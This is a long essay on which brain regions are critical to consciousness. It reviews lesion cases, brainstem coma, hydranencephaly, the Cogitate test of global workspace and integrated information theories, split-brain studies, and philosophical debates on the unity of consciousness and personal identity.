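The surgeons in these thought experiments know which parts of a brain produce experience, but neurologists have to infer this from strokes, head injuries, infections and birth defects, by comparing where the damage is with what the patient can still experience. The amount of missing tissue is a poor guide to how it affects consciousness. People have lived without a cerebellum, which normally holds most of the brain's neurons, while a small stroke in the brainstem can put someone in a coma.

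### Large losses that leave people conscious

*A new case of complete primary cerebellar agenesis* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a 24-year-old woman who went to hospital in China with dizziness and nausea. Scans showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked unaided until she was seven and was still unsteady on her feet, but she was married and had a daughter.

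*Small but Mighty* calls stories about people with no cerebellum and no symptoms a "neuromyth". All the well-studied patients had trouble with movement, such as late walking or slurred speech, and with thinking, such as delayed language or poor school results. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* adds that most of these patients have small remnants of a cerebellum. Many die early, so there are few reports on living patients, and those reports are inconsistent.

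A brain that develops without a cerebellum might also compensate in ways an adult brain could not. But adults who lose part of their cerebellum stay conscious too. Schmahmann and Sherman (1998), in *The cerebellar cognitive affective syndrome*, examined 20 patients whose disease was confined to the cerebellum. Many planned badly, reasoned poorly about space, and showed flat or inappropriate emotions. The damage clearly did not end their experience, but it did alter it if their feelings changed and not just how they expressed them.

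Tononi and Boly say integrated information theory explains the basic fact that consciousness depends on some parts of the brain and not others. On their account, the cerebellum has low φs because it consists largely of small modules that work in parallel and hardly affect one another, so dividing it up would remove little causal power.

The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is a more disputed case. *Long-term effects of bilateral frontal brain lesion* (Mataró, Jurado and colleagues, 2001) describes a Spanish man who fell onto an iron gate in 1937, at 21. A spike went through his head and injured both frontal lobes. Sixty years later he still had difficulty planning and starting things, and he had needed supervision at work, but he had married and raised two children.

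Such patients seem to count against global workspace theory, which gives the prefrontal cortex a leading role in consciousness. Odegaard, Knight and Lau (2017), in *Should a few null findings falsify prefrontal theories of conscious perception?*, reply that injuries rarely destroy the whole region on both sides, and that the surviving tissue may be enough for consciousness. There is also evidence that prefrontal damage has a milder effect on conscious perception. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, flashed digits at 15 patients with prefrontal damage and covered each digit with a mask after a variable delay. The patients needed a longer delay than healthy people to see the digit.

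Someone who needs more time to see something can still see it. The evidence makes it unlikely that anyone needs an entire prefrontal cortex to be conscious, but people may need some of it.

### Damage that removes part of experience

Damage towards the back of the cortex often removes particular contents of consciousness. A stroke in the left visual cortex can take away the right half of what both eyes see. Damage can also cause more specialised losses, as in the case of a woman who could no longer see movement.

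In *Hemianopic anosognosia*, Celesia, Brigell and Vaphiades (1997) studied 32 people who had lost part of their visual field after a stroke, and 20 of them were unaware of the loss. These 20 did not see a black patch where the missing part should have been, and may have noticed only that they kept bumping into door frames on one side.

Integrated information theory offers an explanation for why a patient who loses part of the visual cortex to a stroke doesn't see a black patch. If a grid of neurons in the visual cortex constitutes the experience of space, losing part of the grid removes that part of experienced space, so there is nowhere for a black patch to appear. Similarly, the region behind one's head doesn't look dark. But other theories could also explain the observation. The brain might fill in the gap from memory, or the stroke might have damaged whatever normally checks for missing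 information.

These patients also show that people can be wrong about what they have lost. In Anton's syndrome, which can follow damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, patients insist that they can see although they are blind, so a neurologist who relied only on what they say would underestimate the loss. Patients with blindsight say that they see nothing in part of their visual field but can guess much better than chance where a light flashed. Judging them only by their performance might overestimate what they experience.

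### Damage that causes coma

*Neuroanatomical correlates of brainstem coma* (Parvizi and Damasio, 2003) examined 47 patients with brainstem strokes, nine of whom were in a coma. The comatose patients' lesions overlapped most in the upper pontine tegmentum, an area towards the back of the pons, the middle section of the brainstem. But strokes might often damage this area whether or not they cause a coma. *A human brain network derived from coma-causing brainstem lesions* (Fischer, Boes and colleagues, 2016) therefore compared 12 lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. One small area of the upper tegmentum was damaged in 10 of the 12 comatose patients and one of the other 24.

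Researchers have not found a comparable site in the cortex. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* covers 171 patients with cortical lesions. Sixteen had lost consciousness for a prolonged period, 91 briefly and 64 not at all. Loss of consciousness was not associated with damage to any single site, though with only 16 prolonged cases the researchers could easily have missed one.

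They then used brain scans of 1,000 other people to find out which regions' activity normally rises and falls together, and which moves in opposite directions. Patients were more likely to have lost consciousness if their damage was in areas whose activity normally moves in the opposite direction to that of the upper rear brainstem. These areas are scattered across the brain, slightly more towards the back, and the pattern is especially strong in the claustrum, a thin sheet of neurons beneath the cortex on each side. So damage to the cortex may cause unconsciousness by disrupting a widespread network. It's less clear why areas with this opposite pattern should matter most.

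The central thalamus lies between the brainstem and the cortex and connects to both. Its importance became widely known through Karen Ann Quinlan, an American woman who stopped breathing in 1975 and spent the last ten years of her life in a vegetative state. Kinney and colleagues (1994), in *Neuropathological findings in the brain of Karen Ann Quinlan*, found far worse damage in her thalamus than in her cortex. But she was a single patient, and her cortex was also damaged.

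Hindman and colleagues (2018) report that thalamic strokes that severely impair arousal extend into the brainstem. Damage confined to the thalamus seems to have a milder effect, perhaps because signals can reach the cortex by other routes. *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* concludes that it is still unclear which sites relay the brainstem's input to the cortex.

*Behavioural improvements with thalamic stimulation after severe traumatic brain injury* (Schiff et al., 2007) describes a 38-year-old man who had been minimally conscious for more than six years after an assault. The researchers implanted electrodes in his central thalamus and switched the current on and off over six months without telling his assessors when it was on. With the current on, he was more alert, controlled his limbs better and could take food by mouth.

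He had shown some signs of awareness before the operation, so the electrodes did not bring back a consciousness that had entirely gone. Redinbaugh and colleagues (2020), in *Thalamus modulates consciousness via layer-specific control of cortex*, came closer to doing this in monkeys. They stimulated the central thalamus 50 times a second while the monkeys were under a steady dose of anaesthetic, and the monkeys opened their eyes and moved. When the current stopped, they became unresponsive again. The monkeys could not report whether they had felt anything, and waking behaviour is only indirect evidence that they had.

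### Children born with almost no cortex

If coma follows damage to the brainstem, perhaps consciousness arises there and the cortex only adds to it. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued for roughly this view in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007).

Much of Merker's evidence concerned children with hydranencephaly. In this condition most of both brain hemispheres is missing at birth and fluid fills the space, usually because something cut off their blood supply during pregnancy. Merker read more than 26,000 messages between parents and carers in an internet group, and in 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed and arched their backs when they were not. By playing with them, a familiar adult could take them from smiling to giggling to great excitement.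 Some preferred certain toys or tunes.

Merker argued against explaining this behaviour by the bits of cortex that survive, because the children's abilities don't match the parts they have left. They tend to hear better than they see, although they usually have more visual cortex left than auditory cortex. He suggested that the upper brainstem combines information about where things are, what the body needs and what it could do next, and that this is enough for a simple experience of being a body in a world.

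In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999) had earlier described four children, aged 5 to 17, with little or no cortex. The children could tell familiar people from strangers and learned to associate one thing with another. Shewmon and colleagues suggest that such cases are rare partly because doctors expect children without a cortex to be unconscious, so nobody gives them much to respond to.

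Recognising a parent takes more than a fixed reflex, but it may not require experience, since the brain can do sophisticated processing unconsciously, as it does in people with blindsight. Merker's evidence also came largely from parents, who know their children best but have strong reasons to see a response. However, anyone who dismisses the children's laughter as unconscious needs to explain why they accept laughter as a sign of feeling in an ordinary baby.

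Two neuroscientists have recently offered another argument for the brainstem, based on the fact that stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never hurts (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*). However, *Stimulation of the human cortex and the experience of pain* (Mazzola et al., 2012) analysed 4,160 stimulations in 164 patients and found that only 60 caused pain, all of them in one region, the back of the insula and the tissue next to it. So an equally good explanation is that painful experiences depend on a small area of cortex that electrodes usually miss.

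Even if Merker is right about the children, their cases are only indirect evidence about the removal claim. They lost their hemispheres before birth, presumably before they had any experience, and their brainstems then developed without the hemispheres. This suggests that a consciousness can arise without a cortex, but an adult's consciousness, which developed with a cortex, might not survive losing it. Adults who lose nearly all of their cortex usually show no signs of awareness.

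### Why a necessary part need not constitute experience

Damage to the upper brainstem can end consciousness, but a part can be necessary for experience without constituting it. Stopping the heart can also end consciousness, and nobody concludes that experience takes place in the heart. The brainstem might only keep the cortex in a state where it can produce experience.

There is good evidence that the cortex needs constant input from structures below it to stay in a waking rhythm. According to *A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness*, a cortex cut off from its inputs produces slow waves like those of sleep. *Advances in understanding and treating disorders of consciousness caused by brainstem injury* notes that consciousness may return even if a damaged cortex doesn't recover, as long as enough fibres from the arousal centres survive to reactivate it. The links between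 these centres and the parts of the cortex involved in awareness are strong in healthy people but weaker in patients with disorders of consciousness, and the weaker they are, the worse the patient's condition.

This is all to be expected if the brainstem only enables experience. But Merker could accept it too, because the brainstem might both keep the cortex awake and contribute a basic feeling of its own.

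The opposite inference also fails, because a brain region can be part of someone's consciousness without being necessary for consciousness. People remain conscious without a cerebellum, or with much of the prefrontal cortex gone, but either region might still constitute some of the experience of people who have it.

The ideal experiment for separating the two roles could not produce an observable answer. Researchers would disable one part of the brain, keep everything else working exactly as before, and find out whether the patient's experience changed. If it stayed the same, the part only enabled it. But people use the rest of the brain to report their experiences, so if the cortex carried on exactly as before, the patient would say the same words whether or not anything was missing from the experience.

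A more practical test would be to replace the brainstem's input to the cortex with a crude substitute, such as a steady electrical signal that carried no information about the world or the body. If the patient then saw, heard and felt things in normal detail, that detail couldn't have come from the brainstem. If instead the patient could describe a room but had lost all fear, pleasure and pain, and restoring varied activity in the brainstem brought each feeling back, this would be strong evidence that the brainstem constitutes part of experience. The evidence would be weaker if the brainstem's activity merely caused changes in the cortex that accompanied each feeling, so researchers would have to check for those changes too.

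Jaime Villablanca came closest to this experiment in the 1960s, when he cut through the upper brainstem of cats, separating the forebrain from most of what lies below, and kept them alive for weeks. At first the cortex showed only the slow waves of deep sleep. Later it began to alternate between sleeping and waking rhythms by itself. This suggests that the brainstem's input is critical at the time of the injury but the forebrain can eventually do without most of it. Nobody knows whether these forebrains experienced anything, because they had lost nearly all control over the body.

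The same kind of reasoning works better for vision. Losing either the eyes or the visual cortex makes a person blind, so both are necessary for normal sight. But people who lose their eyes as adults can still dream in pictures. By contrast, a painter whom Oliver Sacks and Robert Wasserman described in 1987 saw only in shades of grey after a car accident, probably because it had damaged the colour areas of his cortex, and in time he also dreamed and imagined without colour. If losing a part removes a kind of experience however it is produced, that part is much more likely to constitute the experience, or at least to be needed for every way of producing it.

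If the brainstem constitutes even the simplest feelings, it is more than the switch McMahan takes it to be, and a patient with no working cortex may still be a subject of experience.

### The Cogitate test

Global workspace theory and integrated information theory disagree about which parts of the cortex matter most. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a direct test of the two theories by the Cogitate collaboration. Proponents of both theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted and what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

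The 256 participants looked at pictures of faces, objects, letters and made-up letters. Each picture stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and faced left, right or forwards. Participants pressed a button when they saw one of two targets. Most of the analyses used the other pictures, which participants saw clearly but did not have to respond to. A brain scanner recorded 120 participants, and sensors that detect the brain's magnetic fields recorded 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls.

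| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where can a computer program read what someone sees from brain activity? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding prefrontal activity. This held. | In the prefrontal cortex too. This held for the kind of picture, but mostly not for the direction it faced. |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture. This held at 25 of 657 electrodes, but information about a face's direction faded after half a second. | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes. Many electrodes showed the first response, but none of the 655 showed the predicted pair. |
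| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. This failed. | Prefrontal and picture-selective areas, briefly. This failed on the agreed measure but held on one that the researchers added later. |

The collaboration regarded the missing synchrony as the biggest problem for integrated information theory, and the lack of a second response when the picture vanished as the biggest problem for global workspace theory. People see a blank screen once the picture is gone, so the workspace should update. The equipment probably does not explain the missing response, because it recorded responses in visual areas when pictures vanished and strong responses in the prefrontal cortex when they appeared.

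Stanislas Dehaene, defending global workspace theory, replied that participants probably stopped thinking about each picture before it vanished, since nothing depended on how long it lasted, and that they may never have been aware of which way it faced. He added that prefrontal neurons that represent different things are mixed together, so an electrode that records tens of thousands of them at once will miss much of that information. He also argued that activity lasting as long as a picture is a poor sign of consciousness, because visual neurons behave this way even under anaesthesia.

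The last point is good. The first is plausible, but it would have been more convincing if proponents had raised it before they saw the results. They had agreed that participants would consciously see every picture for as long as it was on the screen.

Proponents of integrated information theory blamed the missing synchrony on having too few electrodes in the earliest visual areas. Only 12 were there, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. Some synchrony did occur at those frequencies, but it lasted less than three quarters of a second and was mostly a direct response to the picture appearing.

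*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* objects that every picture in the experiment was clearly visible, so the experiment could not test the theory's main claim, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. In a February lecture, Dehaene (2026) cited single-neuron recordings in which 60% to 90% of the neurons recorded in part of the prefrontal cortex followed what was consciously perceived. By contrast, face neurons in a visual area further back also responded to unseen faces.

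Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, argues that the third prediction tested only where each theory places consciousness in the brain, and left the theories' central ideas untouched. In his view, a success should count in favour of an idea only if the matching failure would have counted against it. By that standard, finding synchrony would not have supported the mathematics of integrated information theory, because nobody was going to give up the mathematics when it failed to appear. The neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen doubt that such theories have earned their keep at all, according to Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

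Chis-Ciure's complaint matters less here, because asking which parts are critical is asking about location. A more serious limitation is that the experiment only recorded activity, and Dehaene himself pointed out that such methods can't show what is necessary for experience. Ferrante and colleagues also note that, in some theories, the prefrontal cortex makes contents elsewhere in the brain conscious without supplying any of its own. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* also stresses that the recordings are evidence against the prefrontal cortex supplying the contents of vision, but hardly any evidence against it having this other role. A part with that role could be critical to having any experience even if a computer program could read nothing from its activity.

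Switching off parts of the brain would be a better test. Proponents of integrated information theory predict that people with only their prefrontal cortex inactivated would still see faces, but would lose whatever that region adds, such as a judgment about the face. According to global workspace theory, inactivating enough of the prefrontal cortex should leave them seeing much less. Such experiments are easier to do in animals, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for testing both theories in monkeys and mice.

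### Critical parts and the same subject

Damage studies have found very few parts that are critical to having any experience. The best candidate is a small area of the upper brainstem, and even that may be only an enabling part. Many more parts are critical to particular content, such as colour or the left half of the visual field. A subject who loses one of these still has experience, but without that content.

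The cortex as a whole may be critical even if no piece of it is. Suppose that any third of someone's cortex would be enough to keep them conscious. Then a surgeon could remove any two thirds and the person would still have experiences, but removing all of it would leave them with none. Supporters of the removal claim might do better to say that a consciousness ends when too little is left, rather than when a particular part is removed, as McMahan does when he requires "enough" of the same brain.

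Neurologists rarely ask the separate question of whether the same subject remains. When Schiff's patient became more alert, the researchers recorded what he could do and assumed he was the man who had been assaulted. That is surely reasonable, but their tests would have given the same scores if a new subject had come into existence in his brain.

One patient was asked something like this question. An infection had destroyed his insula on both sides, and one theory holds that this part of the cortex is the basis of the feeling of being oneself. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* quotes an interview in which he said that he had a sense of self. When the interviewer suggested that his mind was somebody else's, he asked when the brain transplant had taken place. His answers are strong evidence against the theory, but they don't establish that he was the same subject as before the infection,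 just as the tests didn't establish this for Schiff's patient.

Operations on awake patients provide better evidence, at least for those who think that a subject lasts as long as its stream of experience. In the mid-twentieth century, Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic while talking to their patients. They reported that consciousness continued without interruption as they removed the tissue. On Dainton and Bayne's view, the person talking at the end of such an operation was therefore the one who had been talking at the beginning. Someone who thinks that experience comes in separate moments would still need a reason to treat an uninterrupted conversation as evidence of a single subject, and Penfield and Jasper could not have found that reason by removing or measuring anything.

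## Whether split-brain surgery makes two consciousnesses

A callosotomy removes no cortex, unlike Penfield and Jasper's operations. The surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, a bundle of at least 200 million nerve fibres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. Both hemispheres keep working. If the operation ends a consciousness, it does so by dividing it rather than by destroying the tissue that produces it.

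Surgeons first performed the operation on people in the late 1930s and now do so rarely. In some patients they also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres, but researchers call all of these patients "split-brain." The effects on everyday life are surprisingly small. Bayne (2008) writes in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that these patients can drive and hold down jobs, and they say they feel the same as before.

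### The classic experiments

In the 1960s, Roger Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga found much larger effects by giving information to one hemisphere at a time. If a patient looks at a point in the middle of a screen, anything that flashes on one side goes to the opposite hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the opposite hand and receives touch from it. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

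In a typical experiment, the word "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right, too briefly for the patient's eyes to move. She says she saw "ring". But she picks out a picture of a key with her left hand, ignoring pictures of a ring and a key-ring.

*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) describes another patient, Joe, who drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after "Texas" appeared on the left, and had no idea why. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, quoted in University of Notre Dame course material, wrote that when "pencil" appears on the left and "toothbrush" on the right, the patient's hands search a pile of hidden objects independently, and each discards the object the other is looking for.

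Joe also played a guessing game. Researchers flashed a digit on the left, and Joe guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for higher or lower, until he said the right number. De Haan and colleagues point out that one person who knew the number but struggled to say it might do the same, though the game looks like a conversation between two people.

### Responses with the "wrong" hand

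The textbook account implies that a patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain* (2017), a study of two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum. Both could detect things anywhere in the visual field and recognise their location, orientation and identity well above chance. They did equally well answering with the left hand, with the right hand or in words, even on trials where they felt confident. But they could not compare something on the left with something on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

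Gazzaniga and others replied in a letter, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*. They gave three other ways to explain such responses:

- **Control of the same-side hand:** Each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, at least for simple pointing.
- **Connections below the cortex:** The operation leaves deeper pathways intact, and these may carry rough information about where things are.
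- **Cross-cueing:** One hemisphere can inform the other through the body, for example by a slight movement of the eyes or face.

The patient L.B. may have used cross-cueing. He could name digits from 2 to 9 that appeared on the left, but he took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out".

Another patient, J.W., shows how easily a response can look unified. When he saw "arrow" on one side and "bow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow, as if he had combined the two ideas. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. Each hemisphere had probably guided the hand for one word, without either combining the two.

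Pinto's group answered that patients have little reason to develop cross-cueing, because in daily life their eye movements bring everything into view of both hemispheres. They also found that pointing took no longer when the signal had to cross between hemispheres. But Volz and colleagues note that Pinto's group did not report response times for the spoken answers, where a delay would be a sign of cueing.

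Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, did further tests on one patient, D.D.C. He saw two shapes for 0.12 seconds and said whether they matched. He did better than chance only when both shapes were on the same side of his visual field. Yet he was highly confident on 52% of the opposite-side trials and only 21% of the same-side trials, and he remarked that the opposite-side trials were easier.

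His confidence counts slightly against the view that the speaker is a separate subject who saw only one shape, since such a subject should find the question puzzling. But the speaker might have filled in the missing side, just as people who lose half their visual field after a stroke often fail to notice the loss.

In a second experiment, D.D.C. saw a circle or a square, followed after a pause by a question mark or an X. He had to name the earlier shape if he saw a question mark and choose "X" if he saw an X. He answered correctly on 81% of trials when the two items were on opposite sides and on 74% when they were on the same side. Pinto and colleagues infer that he has lost automatic integration but retains deliberate, conscious integration.

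That conclusion is too strong. On the trials with a question mark, the only ones where he needed to recall the shape, he scored 69% for opposite sides. Someone who recognised the question mark and guessed the shape would score 50%. Pinto and colleagues estimate that a cue between hemispheres could carry about one bit of information, which is enough to distinguish a circle from a square. They object that he would have noticed using such a strategy, but L.B. noticed his own strategy only because it involved counting.

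### A new group of patients

Fewer adults have the operation today, so the arguments had long relied on the same few people. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a new group in Germany. Three of the patients, N.R., T.J. and L.J., had had the whole corpus callosum cut between six months and three years before testing. The fourth, B.T., was tested about six years after surgery and still had about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) reports that B.T.'s surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested.

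Each task had a version that one hemisphere could do alone and a version that needed both. The table lists the one-hemisphere score first.

| Task | B.T. (splenium left) | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the right, then on the left | 4/4, 4/4 | 4/5, 2/5 | 3/3, 0/3 | No score |
| Locate a touch using the same hand, then the other hand | 10/10, 10/10 | 7/8, 3/8 | 26/26, 4/30 | 3/4, 0/3 |
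| Name an object in the right hand, then in the left hand | 5/5, 4/5 | 5/5, 3/5 | 6/6, 0/1 | 4/5, 1/5 |

In nine out of ten trials, B.T. also correctly judged whether the number of fingers was the same on both sides. N.R. did so in four out of ten.

T.J. had only one trial with an object in her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. But she could locate every touch on that hand with its thumb, so it had not lost its feeling. When she used her right hand to copy patterns with coloured blocks, she failed and said something was wrong with her vision. She then completed most of the patterns quickly with her left hand.

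The pattern across the tasks is convincing, though some individual scores are weak evidence. N.R. named three of five objects in his left hand, and B.T. named only one more. Bekir and colleagues count N.R.'s score as a failure because it was not clearly better than guessing. N.R. also copied block patterns perfectly with both hands, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks in rehabilitation.

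The results support the classic account, but they don't show that Pinto's group was wrong about its own patients. Bekir and colleagues never asked patients to report with the left hand how many fingers they saw. Their patients with a complete cut also had less time to adapt than the people in the older studies, who were tested many years after surgery.

Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned patients from the same group at rest. Petrova (2025), in *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, reports that the study compared four people with a complete cut and two with a partial one to 100 healthy adults. After a complete cut, activity in the two hemispheres was much less coordinated. Coordination looked almost normal in B.T. and in the other partial patient, who had kept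 about 62% of the corpus callosum.

The two hemispheres can show coordinated activity without communicating, since both may be responding to the same sounds or heartbeat. A follow-up study in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society programme notes that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut, even though the patients' behaviour was disconnected. The researchers therefore planned to test whether shared input from a film could produce this apparent integration.

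### Whether the splenium finding supports a sudden split

Integrated information theory predicts that gradually weakening the corpus callosum would suddenly turn one consciousness into two. At first sight, the new results fit this. B.T. lost about 90% of his corpus callosum and behaved like someone with an intact brain, while the patients who lost all of it showed clear disconnection. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold, so that behaviour changes little until too few fibres remain.

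But the threshold the theory predicts isn't a behavioural one, since a patient would presumably behave almost identically just before and just after the split. The difference between B.T. and the others is large, and the researchers have no measurements from patients with some splenium left but less than a centimetre.

Someone who thinks unity comes in degrees can explain the results just as easily. If the fibres are spread evenly and there are 200 million of them, B.T. has about 20 million left. If naming an object in the left hand needs only one million, he would pass the test with 10% of his fibres as he would with all of them, even if his hemispheres now shared much less than before.

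The timing of the tests also complicates the comparison. Some earlier patients with only the splenium left had trouble with particular tasks when researchers tested them two to six months after surgery. B.T.'s brain may have reorganised over six years, but nobody tested him soon after the operation. Michael Miller, who worked on both studies, told Fernandez that his team has started following patients over time, and he still considers it an open question whether unified consciousness is all or nothing.

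So the finding is compatible with a sudden split but hardly supports one. It is more informative about which parts are critical. Most of the corpus callosum is evidently not critical to unified behaviour, at least given enough time to adapt, and such behaviour may depend on whether enough of it remains.

### The case for two subjects

The experiments show that split-brain patients have lost much of their access unity, because what one hemisphere takes in is often unavailable to the other. Whether they have also lost co-consciousness depends on whether both hemispheres experience anything and, if so, what they experience.

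Some early writers thought the right hemisphere was unconscious because it could not speak, but Bayne points out that the same reasoning would make babies unconscious. A better reason to doubt that it is conscious is that it might process information without experience, as people with blindsight seem to. Volz and colleagues reply that it can do much more than that. It can match a picture to a related idea or a spoken word, and remember a picture to compare it with a later one. These abilities don't prove that it is conscious, but most people would accept them as good evidence of consciousness in a patient who had lost her speech.

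If both hemispheres are conscious, there is a simple argument that their experiences are not unified. Bayne sets it out roughly as follows:

1. The patient experiences "key" and, at the same time, experiences "ring".
2. If she experienced them together, she would have an experience of both words.
3. She has no such experience.
4. So she does not experience them together.

The evidence for step 3 is that she never mentions or acts on the two words together. Bayne and David Chalmers once suggested that she might experience both words without being able to use them together, much as Sperling's participants may have seen more letters than they could name. Bayne later objected that Sperling's participants said they had seen more than they could report, while split-brain patients do not say this.

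Sperry thought that each hemisphere had its own consciousness. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter agrees, and argues in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that if there are two streams of consciousness, there must be two subjects to have them. She also thinks there are two agents and two minds.

The usual objection to the claim that split-brain patients have two consciousnesses is that they are too unified. Bayne cites a patient, N.G., who could not match a pattern in her right hand to one on the left of a screen, but could match a pattern in her left hand to one on the right. Most split-brain patients can also combine information from both sides about size and movement. Some philosophers therefore suggest that patients have two streams of consciousness only during experiments. It is hard to see why a second stream would appear then, since the brain's structure does not change when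 a patient enters a laboratory.

However, sharing information isn't the same as sharing an experience. Two people on the telephone can work out whether their patterns match, and nobody concludes that they have one consciousness. Volz and colleagues hold that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness that interact closely. Bayne replies that if both hemispheres take in the same information, one patient must have two exactly similar experiences at once, and he doubts that this makes sense. But his argument assumes that both experiences belong to one subject, so it doesn't affect Schechter's view that they belong to two.

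Schechter nevertheless holds that a split-brain patient is only one person. The patient's speaking hemisphere uses "I" for everything the body does. She may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something her left hand did, but Schechter notes that she never says "She did it", as if somebody else were responsible. On this view, being one person depends partly on how the subjects think of themselves, and neither thinks of itself as separate from the other.

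That seems a fragile basis for being one person, since an explanation of the experiments might change the speaker's mind. Schechter could reply that even a patient who knows all about the experiments cannot tell by introspection which hemisphere began an action. This makes the unity of the person more stable, but it could also mean that the patient is permanently wrong about how many people she is.

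### One subject whose consciousness switches

Bayne accepts that the argument about "key" and "ring" has considerable force, but questions its assumption that the patient experiences the two words at the same time. On his "switch model", consciousness moves back and forth between the hemispheres, so the patient always has a single, fully unified stream.

Sperry and two colleagues showed split-brain patients faces made from the left half of one person's face and the right half of another's. When patients picked out a matching face, they usually chose the one that matched the half on the left, whichever hand they used. When they named the face, they usually named the person shown in the half on the right. One explanation is that the task determines which hemisphere is conscious.

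Other experiments suggest that both hemispheres can do demanding work at the same time. In a 1985 study, patients remembered two sequences of patterns, one on each side, and could match either to a later sequence. People with intact brains could not remember both. In another experiment, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides as when it was all on one side. Dividing the display did not help people with intact brains.

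A supporter of switching could answer that consciousness moves very quickly between the hemispheres, or that one hemisphere does its part unconsciously. But if such difficult work can be unconscious, we have less reason to think the right hemisphere is ever conscious.

The model also requires a subject to keep moving between the hemispheres after the main connection between them has been cut. A similar jump between sets of neurons troubled Percy and Gómez-Emilsson, though deeper connections survive the operation and might let the subject cross.

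### Partial unity and no definite number

The philosopher Michael Lockwood proposed that consciousness can be partly unified. For example, if the patient in the key-ring experiment is also hungry, she could experience "key" together with the hunger and "ring" together with the hunger, but not "key" together with "ring".

Dainton's overlap model makes experience partially unified over time, but he thinks that experiences at a single moment cannot be. Bayne agrees that partial unity at a moment is hard even to conceive of, and Lockwood himself had doubts. Bayne notes that we can't imagine what it is like to be a bat but have no trouble with the idea that it is like something, whereas the very idea of partial unity seems to be the problem.

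The fact that people find partial unity inconceivable is a fairly weak reason to reject it, because everyone who finds it so presumably has a unified consciousness. The pattern of evidence favours partial unity, and so does the anatomy. Surgeons leave the brainstem whole, so if Merker is right that the brainstem produces simple feelings, both hemispheres could share them. But nobody has found a way to tell partial unity, in which the hemispheres might share one feeling of hunger, from two subjects with exactly similar feelings.

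In 1971, Nagel drew the more radical conclusion that there may be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, explains that this casts doubt on whether the idea of a single mind makes sense, and so on any account of persons that relies on it.

Nagel's conclusion would explain why the evidence is mixed, but the evidence could also be mixed because there is a definite fact that is hard to observe. De Haan and colleagues, who include people from both sides of the dispute, agree in their joint review that the evidence so far does not settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

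They also propose a test in which a patient would choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity, which a scanner could detect in each hemisphere separately. Over 40 trials, two independent choosers would agree about ten times by chance, while a single chooser would produce matching answers every time. Frequent disagreement would be strong evidence for two agents, but constant agreement would be harder to interpret, because one hemisphere might have made every choice and passed it to the other.

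### What became of the original consciousness

If the patient has a single consciousness after the operation, whether it switches or is only partly unified, it can be the one she had before. If she now has two, it is unclear which of them, if either, is the original. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* explores this problem with a cleaner case. Parfit imagines that he is one of identical triplets. His body and his brothers' brains are fatally injured, so surgeons transplant one half of his brain into each brother's body. Two people wake up, and both have his character and seem to remember his life.

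Parfit would clearly have survived if only one of his hemispheres had been transplanted successfully, because people can live with one hemisphere. It is hard to believe that he would survive as neither recipient just because both transplants succeeded.

The same answer is stranger for callosotomy. If the operation makes two minds, McMahan's requirement that the brain not divide between two successors implies that the patient's consciousness ended during surgery, while both hemispheres were still healthy. It also implies that the surgeon could have saved that consciousness by destroying one hemisphere, since there would then have been only one successor.

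Perhaps, then, the original survives as just one of the two. In Parfit's case, nothing favours either person. In a split-brain patient, the left hemisphere's ability to speak doesn't seem enough to make it the original, since people survive strokes that take away their speech. Both hemispheres also seem equally able to recognise a photograph of the patient as a picture of herself.

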